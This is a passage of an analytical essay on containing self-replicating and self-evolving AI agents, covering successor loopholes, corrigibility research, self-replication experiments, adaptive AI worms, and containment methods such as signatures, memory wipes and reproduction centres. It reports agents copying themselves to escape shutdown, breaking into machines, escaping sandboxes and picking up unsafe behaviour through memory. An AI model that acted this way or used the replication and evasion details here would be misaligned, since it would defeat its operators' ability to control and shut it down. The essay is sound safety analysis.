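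But a printed copy is harmless by itself. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* distinguishes replication, which copies the genetic information, from reproduction, which makes a new offspring. The Python line only replicates. Its output becomes a second running program when something saves and executes it. For an agent built on a language model, the copy also needs the model's parameters or access to a service that runs them. A limit must therefore apply to what a program can do to the world: whether it can start processes, write to other computers, spend money or reach a model. The coding agent can then keep Python without being able to run anything outside its test environment.

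### The successor loophole

A rule that an agent may not modify itself still leaves it free to build a different agent. If the coding agent cannot edit its own files but can create new ones, it could write a second agent with a better search tool and fewer restrictions, hand over its unfinished work and shut down without breaking the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff treated self-modification and the building of successors as one problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors that share their essential properties.

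The same loophole appears in research on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models a car factory whose controlling agent can pause production to build a second assembly line, run by a sub-agent. One kind of sub-agent stops when the main agent signals it, and the other cannot be stopped. Some versions of the main agent would accept being stopped themselves but were indifferent to whether they built the unstoppable kind. Changes to the main agent's goals could suppress the building of unstoppable sub-agents, but one change also gave the main agent a weak incentive to lobby.

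An obvious fix is to let an agent build only agents that have the same restriction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) does this for corrigibility by rewriting an agent's goal so that the best policy is to accept updates and create only agents that do the same, with no loss of performance when nobody requests an update. However, the proof applies to the best policy for a stated goal, and a trained model may pursue a different goal.

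Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that hereditary guarantees are difficult for an agent that acts only on what it can prove, because it runs into trouble when it tries to certify a successor whose logic is as strong as its own. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results that avoid this particular obstacle for agents that weigh probabilities instead. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that each agent refuse to create successors without the original restrictions, and asks whether it is too great a drawback that the line could then never improve its basic logic. Preventing that improvement is close to what someone who wants to limit evolvability is trying to do.

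The loophole also affects which agents belong to a lineage. If the coding agent assembles a new agent from a design it found online, the new agent may inherit nothing from the coding agent. A biologist would hardly call the new agent a descendant, and a limit on inheritance alone would not cover it. For containment, any agent that another agent builds has to count as its successor, even if the two have nothing in common.

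### Which acts the first premise needs

The argument's first premise is that grave danger begins when agents can build new agents without people. This is implausible if "building a new agent" covers all five acts. Agents that start more instances of themselves can waste money and compete with one another within an account, but the operator can end them all by closing the account. Forbidding agents to start more instances would prevent a good deal of useful parallel work and add little safety.

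Copying to a machine that the operators do not control is more serious, because they can no longer end the lineage by switching off their own machines. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that works against one should work against the rest. Modified successors can escape that defence, though they are manageable on machines that people control, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which its designers could stop at any time. The two abilities are far more dangerous together, because a lineage that changes as it spreads beyond human control has entered the ecosystem scenario.

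Assembling an agent from a description matters because it can replace either ability. An agent that cannot access its own parameters could download an open-weight model, build a scaffold around it and run the resulting agent on a rented server. Training a new model would make a lineage more powerful, but a lineage could be gravely dangerous without doing so, and a limit that applied only to training would therefore come too late.

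Computer viruses that rewrite their own code pose a problem for this account, because they spread to machines their creators do not control and their copies differ, yet they have not caused a catastrophe. The changes disguise such a virus without giving it new abilities, so in von Neumann's terms it has no D that improves.

The premise is therefore most plausible in a narrower form, in which grave danger begins when an agent can set up a working successor on a machine outside its operators' control without an informed human decision. The successor must also be able to do the same and pass on new abilities. An assessor can use these conditions to decide which agents get U = 1 in the bound on a lineage.

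## How near present agents are to building others

The second premise is that agents cannot yet build new agents without people, and that they would gain this ability by evolving or modifying themselves. Researchers have tested the ability directly since 2024. Reports of their work often fail to distinguish between an agent that copies itself when told to, an agent that does so unasked, and a population of copies that sustains itself and evolves. Nearly all the measurements are of agents that were told to copy themselves.

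Any agent with a command line can start another instance with one command. Moving to another machine is almost as easy for an agent that rents its model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that connects them to a language model. Copying the agent only requires copying the files. The essay describes this as much easier than moving a frontier model's parameters, and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses.

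### Copying an agent together with its model

It is harder for an agent to take its model along. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, 2025) sets a demanding standard for this. The agent must create a running copy with the same functions on another device, and the copy must keep running if the original stops. To do this, the agent has to get access to the device, transfer the code and parameters, and start both the model and the agent program that uses it. The team used open-weight models because an agent can take them with it.

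The Fudan group's first study, in December 2024, tested two models with about 70 billion parameters each. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working replica in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. In March 2025 Pan and colleagues ran ten trials with each of 32 models, and 11 of the models produced a working replica. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The models had to work out the procedure themselves, but the researchers had told them to replicate and let them use the target, a virtual machine with basic software already installed.

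These results conflicted with those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had reported between April 2024 and February 2025 that their flagship models could complete only a few of the key steps. The models in the Fudan study ranked well below those flagships on public leaderboards, so the difference probably came from the scaffold and the choice of task. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check.

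The UK AI Security Institute also tested the steps separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five advanced models on 201 tasks covering four areas of replication: acquiring resources, extracting model parameters, copying onto new computers and persisting there. Testing the steps separately shows where an agent fails, but it can make full replication look closer than it is. If failures are independent, an agent that completes each of four steps 80 per cent of the time will complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

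Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, made the task harder in May 2026 by requiring agents to break into the target first. Corsummit, a website that summarises the results, reports success rates of 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and 6 to 19 per cent for the older Qwen3.5-122B. Only the open-weight Qwen models could have copied their own parameters, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not release theirs, although Corsummit describes all the models as doing so. The figure for Opus therefore measures how often it broke in and installed a working agent. The 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B is the better estimate of full self-copying.

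Qwen3.6-27B also spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction, as The Slop reports. The last copy was still running when the researchers stopped the experiment after three stages. Live in the Future lists several ways Palisade had made this easier: the targets ran software that a competent administrator would have patched, their chips could run a model, and the scaffold approved every command automatically. One outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That description seems fair, but such a worm is still an agent that builds other agents.

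A month later, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported releasing such a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and household devices. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In 15 seven-day runs without human intervention, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and went through up to seven generations. It installed the model on machines with a suitable processor, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended.

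The researchers had put common weaknesses on every machine, and they had also helped the model. Small models lose track of what they have found and write faulty code, and earlier studies had judged them too weak to replicate. Guan and colleagues therefore wrote a scaffold that divided the work into phases, stored discoveries and supplied technical knowledge when it was needed. They conclude that small models could already decide well enough and had mainly lacked information. This matters for the proposal because a self-modifying agent can rewrite its scaffold. People wrote this one, but a lineage of agents might in principle write its own.

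Zhou and Freeman then asked whether an agent could manage without data-centre hardware. According to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), they bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes more than twenty minutes.

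Their most complete test used a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, rather than the real boxes. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 went through the full copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes how the test was simplified. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because they were too small for it. A different model ran on the real boxes, but it did not spread.

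Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Michael Bailey, also critical, said in Engadget that he expects a real AI botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to install a small coordination program on each device and direct it from elsewhere in the network. Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Models of up to 30 billion parameters already manage many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models of this size will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. Chris Canal told Engadget that he would have said the time to really worry was around the summer of 2027.

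### Modified successors and assembled agents

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine routinely produce modified successors on their designers' machines. Zhou and Freeman tested a simpler kind of inheritance, in which copies of a 9-billion-parameter model tried to get a model running on new hardware and left notes for later copies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives the final rate as a range, from 61 to 84 per cent.

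Bailey argues that an AI botnet could change its behaviour, as some existing worms do, only by retraining its models. The notes suggest retraining is not always necessary, since these agents improved while their parameters stayed fixed. However, they improved at a single step, getting a model to run, which does not show that a lineage would get better at the whole process of spreading.

Inherited changes can also affect how safely an agent behaves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts as they expand their own memory and tools, and that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. An agent that starts with a rule against launching other agents might therefore have successors that no longer follow it.

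Some of the same experiments are evidence that agents can assemble other agents from a description. In Palisade's test, Opus had to install an agent that ran on a model other than its own. The 9-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's tests got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is a large part of assembling an agent. Pan and colleagues considered installing someone else's open-source agent less dangerous than self-copying, because the installed agent could not then copy itself. That was reasonable for the agents of early 2025, but it is no longer safe to assume, because Qwen3.6-27B has formed a chain of copies.

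Capable models are also easy to obtain. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities are similar to those of Opus 4.6, the model with the 81 per cent success rate. An agent that builds a successor around a downloaded model can therefore use a strong one if it finds a computer large enough to run it.

### Designing and training new models

The evidence on training new models comes mainly from AI companies' accounts of their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work throughout. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the figure depends on how those models divide the work and what they classify as leading it. If the method stayed the same, the rise is more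 informative than the exact level.

Less direct measures, based on coding, also show rapid growth. Anthropic stated in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company contributed in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported eight times as much code per engineer per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI.

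One internal test comes closer to model-building because it asks each new model to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), which covers the June post, describes a forecast about the whole process, that systems that build, test and improve themselves may come sooner than expected.

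All this work takes place on company hardware, and an escaped agent would have far less computing power. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which is made up of hijacked household devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have the combined power of at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Companies train leading models on many thousands of such chips.

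### Unprompted copying and lasting populations

The success rates for replication all come from agents told to replicate or from a worm built to spread. There is less evidence about agents that copy themselves unasked. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that people meant to shut them down. Some of the agents copied themselves to another device to keep pursuing their goal. Because the scenario was designed to provoke copying, the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same.

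Liu and colleagues added a scenario of this kind, in which agents face persistent threats of termination, to their assessment of 13 models. Six of the models are proprietary, so an agent running on one of them could not make a fully separate copy by the Fudan standard, whatever its motive.

Agents have also misbehaved outside tests of replication. Digital Trends describes an incident earlier in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in which OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and left notes for other agents, apparently without being asked. Leaving notes is not the same as building an agent, however. In any case, an agent's reluctance to copy itself unasked offers limited protection, because one person can tell it to.

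A population lasts only if each agent leaves at least one successor on average before someone removes it. In the worm study, five generations produced a total of 20.4 new copies, or roughly one and a half successors per copy if every generation grew by the same factor. This is above one, but nobody was removing the copies, and the researchers had prepared machines for the worm to infect. The network was also so small that the worm would soon have run out of targets.

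Copies would multiply slowly on household devices. Zhou and Freeman expect their number to double over a period of days, partly because their smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz. At four days per doubling, one copy would take about ten weeks to become 133,000, even if nobody removed any. Defenders would have time to react, but they would have to clean or isolate the devices one by one because there would be no central server to switch off.

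None of these experiments shows a population that both sustains itself and evolves. The worm spread through several generations, but the main results measure how far it spread, not whether later copies were better at spreading. The agents that passed on notes did improve, but they were practising one step under supervision. To evolve in the wild, agents would have to both spread and inherit improvements, and the better variants would have to leave more successors. Spread and inherited improvement have now been shown separately, so a combination is plausible, but the experiments don't show how well it would work against people trying to stop it.

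### Where the premise still holds

The first half of the premise is false for agents built on strong models. An agent running on a model like GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6, with a command line and network access, can already set up another agent on a poorly protected machine when told to, so limiting its evolvability can't keep it from gaining that ability. If the coding agent runs on such a model, whether it builds others depends mainly on its permissions, the security of the machines it can reach, and whether its own goals or someone's instructions lead it to do so.

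There is also little evidence that agents would gain this ability by evolving, as the premise claims. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, although it is less than a quarter of the size. That gain came from Alibaba's work on its models, not from evolution in a lineage of agents. The passing of notes is the best evidence here for the evolutionary route, but it covers only one step.

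A limit on evolvability could still be useful for capable agents if it aimed instead to keep replicating agents from adapting to the defences against them. Other measures would have to prevent the replication.

The original premise still holds for much weaker agents. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that runs some of the devices in his house, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Such a model is far from able to carry out a long installation on an unfamiliar machine. The premise also holds for narrow controllers that choose from a fixed menu of commands, and for digital organisms that copy themselves freely inside a simulated computer but cannot set up anything outside it.

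A limit on inherited change could block a real route by which these agents might gain the ability, provided nobody gives them a stronger model or better tools. The number of such agents depends on how capable small models become. In March 2025, the smallest model to replicate in the Fudan tests had 14 billion parameters, and it succeeded once in ten trials on a machine it was allowed to use. By October 2026, a 9-billion-parameter model could do one of the hardest steps on most of the hardware Anthropic tried.

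## Limits on variation and inheritance

An agent too weak to build others might gain that ability through a series of inherited changes. People can interrupt that series by keeping successors identical to their parents, or by allowing differences but preventing later generations from inheriting them.

### Exact copying

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, made the fullest early case for suppressing variation. Freitas and Merkle were writing about molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which microscopic machines would build products molecule by molecule and might also copy themselves. They considered evolvability undesirable in such machines but expected it to tempt engineers, because hardware that evolved unchecked would probably gain capabilities faster than hardware that people designed.

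Freitas and Merkle's remedy was to have every machine produce the same design, generation after generation. The machines would still multiply, and one design could still crowd out another, but no new design would appear. They advised against letting replicators exchange parts of their descriptions, as bacteria do, and against descriptions that can grow longer. They would also give up the universal constructor, which von Neumann had included because he wanted machines that could become more complex. Von Neumann preferred to describe a machine with a recipe, a list of construction steps, but Freitas and Merkle thought a blueprint of where each part goes was safer. A mutation early in a recipe can change the whole body, while a late one may only adjust a detail, giving selection changes of every size to act on.

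They also relied on the brittleness of engineered designs. Yudkowsky, whom they quote, observed that evolved organisms are the product of many small changes that each left a working organism, so further small changes often work too. Human engineers reach a design by reasoning, and a random error in it usually breaks the machine. Language-model agents are much less brittle, because much of what they inherit is ordinary prose, and a prompt nearly always still works if a word is misspelt or two sentences are swapped.

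The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up similar guidelines after a February 1999 workshop that Merkle attended. Under the guidelines, as listed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, replicated information should be error-free, replicating systems should leave audit trails, and developers should discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, also recommends against any replicator design that can survive mutation or evolve. Compliance was voluntary, and developers scored themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious". Nobody has built a molecular replicator of this kind, so neither view has been tested in practice.

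### Making a changed copy fail

Copying is never perfect, so the replicator needs a way to reject bad copies. Freitas and Merkle suggested a checksum, a short number computed from the whole description. The replicator recomputes it for each copy and halts construction if the result is wrong. The copy could also mark itself for disposal or self-destruct. They found a rough parallel in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that can recognise and delete foreign genes in its chromosomes.

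Suppose a program is one megabyte long, or 8 million bits, and the copying process gets one bit in a trillion wrong. The expected number of errors per copy is

8 × 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 8 × 10⁻⁶,

so about one copy in 125,000 contains an error. That is rare for a single line of descent, but a population that makes a million copies a day would produce about eight altered ones daily.

Now add a 256-bit check. If the check behaves like a random function, an altered copy passes with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that any given copy is both altered and accepted is

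8 × 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸³.

At a million copies a day, the average wait for one such copy would be about 4 × 10⁷³ years.

The checking routine would fail long before then. On the processors in most personal computers, the instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. If that bit flips, a routine that depends on it may accept faulty copies and reject sound ones. At the same error rate, such a flip would coincide with a faulty copy about once in 340 million years. That is still a very long time, but a longer checksum would not extend it. The system's reliability depends on the checker, and especially on whether the agent can alter it.

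A checksum also does not protect against an agent that edits its program on purpose, since the agent can compute a new checksum for the new version. A digital signature solves this part of the problem. The developer signs the approved program with a secret key, and the computer verifies the signature with the matching public key. If the coding agent rewrites its own program, it cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a launcher that starts only signed programs will not run the new version.

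The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting a replicator's description so that any copying error randomises the blueprint. This would work like the scrambling function in the 20-bit problem, but it depends on the cipher. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips exactly one bit of the decrypted text, so mutations have the same effect as they would without encryption. Other methods garble only a short block. The designer would need a cipher that scrambles the entire description, or would have to add a signature. Neither helps if the agent holds the keys, because it can then decrypt its description, edit it and encrypt it again.

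### What exact copying leaves open

Digital organisms that do their own copying can make inexact copies even on reliable hardware. In Tierra, once the community had become complex enough, evolution could continue without random mutation because parasites that copied inaccurately moved pieces of code from one organism to another.

Offspring can also inherit changes that are not in the description. Freitas and Merkle quote nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagined a robot arm whose construction error makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint stays the same. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

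Language-model agents routinely behave differently while running the same software, which was an unusual exception for molecular machines. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the personal agent OpenClaw keeps its skills, persona, operating rules and memory in files that it loads at the start of every session and updates as it learns. Because of these files, two OpenClaw agents can run identical, correctly signed software and still behave very differently. Leaving the files out of the signature allows the lineage to keep evolving, but including them stops the agent from learning.

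Deliberate redesign is another gap. The coding agent has to run the code it writes in order to test it. The Python interpreter that runs this code can be signed and never change, so a check on the interpreter would find nothing wrong even if the code defined a new agent. To close this gap, people would have to require a signature on every script and read each script before signing it.

### Frozen parts and wiped memory

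Limits on inheritance let an agent change but keep its successors from receiving the changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its model parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience, to perform better later. Context includes the prompt and memory, and architecture means how the agent organises its steps or divides work among several agents. People can freeze each of these components, wipe it between runs, or forbid the agent to pass it on.

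A frozen component is one that an agent can use but not write to. Model parameters are the easiest to freeze. An agent that calls a hosted model usually cannot change them, and an operator can keep an open-weight model on a read-only disk. Files are harder to freeze because the agent learns by writing to them. Wang, Tu and colleagues instructed OpenClaw to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for its owner's approval. Across four models, the average share of malicious edits that succeeded fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but legitimate updates also fell by about 93 per cent because the agents could not tell the two apart. An instruction is also weaker than a technical lock, and one model still accepted about 17 per cent of the malicious edits. A lock would block those edits, but it would also prevent all learning through these files.

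Wiping means that every run starts from the same stored state. In Cadotte's equation, a complete wipe makes Qᵢⱼ, the fraction of parent i's offspring that are of variant j, the same for every parent. It becomes a single number Qⱼ and comes out of the sum:

qⱼ′ = Qⱼ (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ) / (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ) = Qⱼ.

If every wipe restores the original mix, differences in offspring numbers cancel out. In the earlier illustration, the notes that made an agent split its work more often would then stay in 10 per cent of the copies instead of taking over.

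In this model, the wipe has a large effect even if it misses one copy in ten at random. The variant then settles at about 10.5 per cent and could never exceed 19 per cent, because the wiped copies contribute 9 points and the missed ones at most 10. Long sequences of change become especially unlikely. If a copy and its descendants each leave one and a half successors on average, faithful inheritance gives the copy about 58 descendants in the tenth generation. With the wipe, the expected number whose notes survived all ten generations is 0.15¹⁰, or about six billionths. These figures assume that the wipe misses copies at random, and would not hold for a copy that could hide its notes.

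A wipe at the end of a run would come too late to stop a system like Continual Harness, which changes itself within a single run, from building on its earlier changes. Lessons can also persist in an agent's work. The coding agent leaves comments and test scripts in the software it maintains, and the next version reads them. Biologists call it ecological inheritance when ancestors leave their descendants an altered environment, as beavers do with a dam. An operator can delete the agent's notes but can't delete the software, because the customer is paying for it.

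According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a forgotten agent memory stays lost unless someone reintroduces it from outside, whereas a biological trait can reappear through genetic recombination. This claim is probably too strong, since the same model doing the same job may well rediscover what was forgotten. It is more convincing for safety rules, because if a rule was recorded only in an agent's memory and that memory is wiped, later generations cannot know that the rule existed. Operators who wipe memory should therefore keep the rules in a read-only file.

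A milder limit lets the agent make tools and notes for its own use but not pass them to successors, which start with an approved set. Enforcing this requires knowing what each version received. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, tool libraries and adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model). They also want every variant to be signed and revocable.

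Revoking a variant does not necessarily remove what its descendants have learned from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about repairing descendants or about what happens when an agent starts adapting again after a repair. Most of the work is about keeping a harmful influence out or blocking its immediate effects. Repair is harder to demonstrate than attack because an attacker needs only one working route, while a repair has to cover every place where the influence could become active again. Preventing inheritance is therefore much safer than trying to reverse it.

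### How much each channel can carry

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) traced unwanted changes in self-evolving agents through four channels: model, memory, tools and workflow. The paper measured safety, not the ability to build new agents, but its results give a good idea of how much an agent's behaviour can change through each channel.

Freezing a model's parameters does not prevent an agent's behaviour from changing through memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder work on software repair tasks for three rounds and summarise the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of 160 requests for malicious code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's parameters were the same throughout.

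Leading models also received hand-written records of past actions and customer feedback in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings before but harmed the interests of users or others. None did so without the records. In a longer simulation of customer service, an agent remained stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

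These results strongly support wiping memory, at least as a defence against this kind of change. A softer measure, telling the models to treat memories only as references, reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

Models that trained on coding tasks they had created themselves gradually became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before the self-training.

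Shao and colleagues tested how safely agents reuse their own tools by giving them pairs of similar tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it on a second archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. These comprised 34.5 per cent in which the tool was faulty and 31 per cent in which the agent used a sound tool carelessly. A ban on inherited tools would have addressed only the failures involving faulty tools, and perhaps not all of those, because an agent writing a new tool could repeat the mistake. The team also tested tools from outside the lineage by hiding malicious code in popular GitHub projects. Even the most careful model refused to turn these projects into tools only 7.3 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to assess safety first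 raised the refusal rate to 69 per cent.

An automated search spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps in a coding system's workflow to improve its performance. The system's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which for a malicious request could also be the most harmful. A reviewer would probably have approved the workflow because it looked harmless.

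The models in these experiments are old, and the percentages for current models may be quite different. But current agents still have all four channels, and closing one does not close the others. If an operator closes all four, the agent is no longer self-evolving under Gao and colleagues' definition.

### Which lineages these limits would hold back

Exact copying is enough to stop evolution when random copying errors are the only source of variation and something outside the population does the copying and checking. A simulator could impose exact copying on digital organisms. The molecular replicators that Freitas and Merkle had in mind would also be good candidates. Both kinds of replicator can copy themselves from the start, however, so the limit would keep them from gaining new abilities but not from multiplying.

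The original proposal is better suited to a household controller that chooses from a fixed menu of commands. If the controller has a signed program and is reset daily, its lineage should never become able to build an agent unless someone replaces the program. The controller loses little under these limits because it has little to learn.

Weak language-model agents need much stricter treatment, with the model, prompt and tools frozen and memory wiped often. How much this achieves depends on how far the agent is from success. In Anthropic's experiment, inherited notes raised the success rate at getting a model running from 45 to 84 per cent. Without them it would presumably have stayed near 45 per cent. But if attempts are independent and a failed agent can try again, the chance of at least one success in three is

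1 − 0.55³ ≈ 83 per cent.

Cutting off inheritance would therefore mean this agent needs a couple of extra attempts at that step. It would be far more effective against something like Saxton's one-billion-parameter model, which would need many improvements in a row and is unlikely to make them all in one run.

An agent running on a strong model can already build another agent in a single run, so wiping its notes and tools could at most slow its adaptation to defences, and each new copy might rediscover some of what was wiped. In exchange for this modest protection, the coding agent's operator would lose the notes and tools that make the agent better at its job.

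## Limits on reproduction and on what agents depend on

An operator who needs the coding agent's notes and tools can leave them alone and restrict its reproduction instead. The agent can then change freely, but it can't have descendants unless someone supplies what they need, such as a processor that can run them, a factory that builds them, permission to start, or money to rent a server.

### An artificial world

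Organisms in Tierra are programs for a computer that exists only as software, so they cannot run directly on a real processor. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gave this computer 32 instructions, each five bits long, and wrote a single ancestor of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. A simulator, itself an ordinary program, interprets each instruction and carries it out inside a reserved block of memory. The same bits would mean something else or nothing to a real processor, so an organism that ended up on a computer without the simulator would be inert.

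Variation inside this world is unrestricted. The simulator flips bits at random, and offspring inherit the changes. A single flipped bit produced a parasite. The flip made an organism mistake a marker in the middle of its program for the one at the end, so it copied only its first 45 instructions into its offspring and left out the copying routine. Ray had barred organisms from writing to one another's memory, but not from reading or running the code there, so the offspring could reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine.

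Resistant organisms of 79 instructions then appeared, but a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance. Other hosts took over the simulated processor of any parasite that ran their copying routine and made it copy them instead. These hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and gave rise to forms that could reproduce only next to a similar neighbour. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between the neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

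All this happened under a population limit. When memory was about 80 per cent full, with some 375 organisms of the original size, a routine called the reaper began removing mainly old or faulty organisms. This kept numbers down but didn't stop evolution, because each death made room for a new variant. One long run produced organisms of 1,180 different sizes. Capping how many agents exist at once therefore does little to limit evolvability unless something also restricts how many can replace them.

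Ray chose a simulated computer partly for safety. He warned that evolution in real machine code might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. *Containment* (Ray, 1995) applies the same reasoning to a plan to spread Tierra across a network. The organisms would move between participating computers, but only the simulator, which does not evolve, would send anything over the real network. It would connect only to other installations of Tierra, and the organisms would have no way to detect or reach the real machines. Ray also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send, and considered charging organisms for network access so that they would evolve to use less. Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

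Ray compared the simulator to a mail program. Nobody controls the people who write emails, and some are malicious, but their messages travel through the network as harmless data. The conclusion in Ray (1996), *The Virtual Machine*, that the design provides "absolute security" is too strong, because a flaw in Tierra's simulator could in principle let an organism's data interfere with the simulator itself. In 1988 the Morris worm spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program. Still, a randomly mutating organism would be very unlikely to exploit such a flaw. Escaping would take many correct steps in the machine code of a real processor, and the early steps would probably bring no advantage inside Tierra, as in the all-or-nothing version of the 20-bit problem.

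The coding agent faces no such barrier, because it writes Python and shell commands that ordinary computers run. An operator can confine it to a virtual machine, but that simulated computer imitates a standard one, so a script that gets out will work on millions of other computers. The comparison with mail also fails when the recipient is a language model, since a message can then act as a program. A private language that no real computer runs would restore the barrier, but it would also make the agent useless for repairing real software. A household controller would lose much less by using a private language. If it can only output codes for "light on" and "heating off", it is in nearly the same position as an organism in Tierra.

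### Reproduction through a single centre

Present-day robots cannot build bodies for their offspring, so people can control their reproduction by controlling the factory that makes them. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) proposed this form of containment in *Robot Evolution*. In the systems they describe, a robot's genotype is a digital specification sheet. Software creates an offspring's sheet by mutating one parent's sheet or mixing the sheets of two parents. 3D printers then make the body parts, and industrial arms assemble them with ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors.

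Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in one or a few reproduction centres. Staff could keep track of the robots, limit how many the centre produces per day, and test each newborn before releasing it. They could also examine a robot's specification and destroy it before the centre builds the robot. A "kill switch" would halt evolution by shutting down reproduction. Robots would lose the ability to "decide" when and with whom to mate, a feature borrowed from nature and described in *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), which Eiben co-wrote.

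The daily limit restricts evolution more than Tierra's memory limit does, because it caps births rather than the number alive at once. A centre that builds ten robots a day can produce at most 3,650 variants a year, however many older robots break down.

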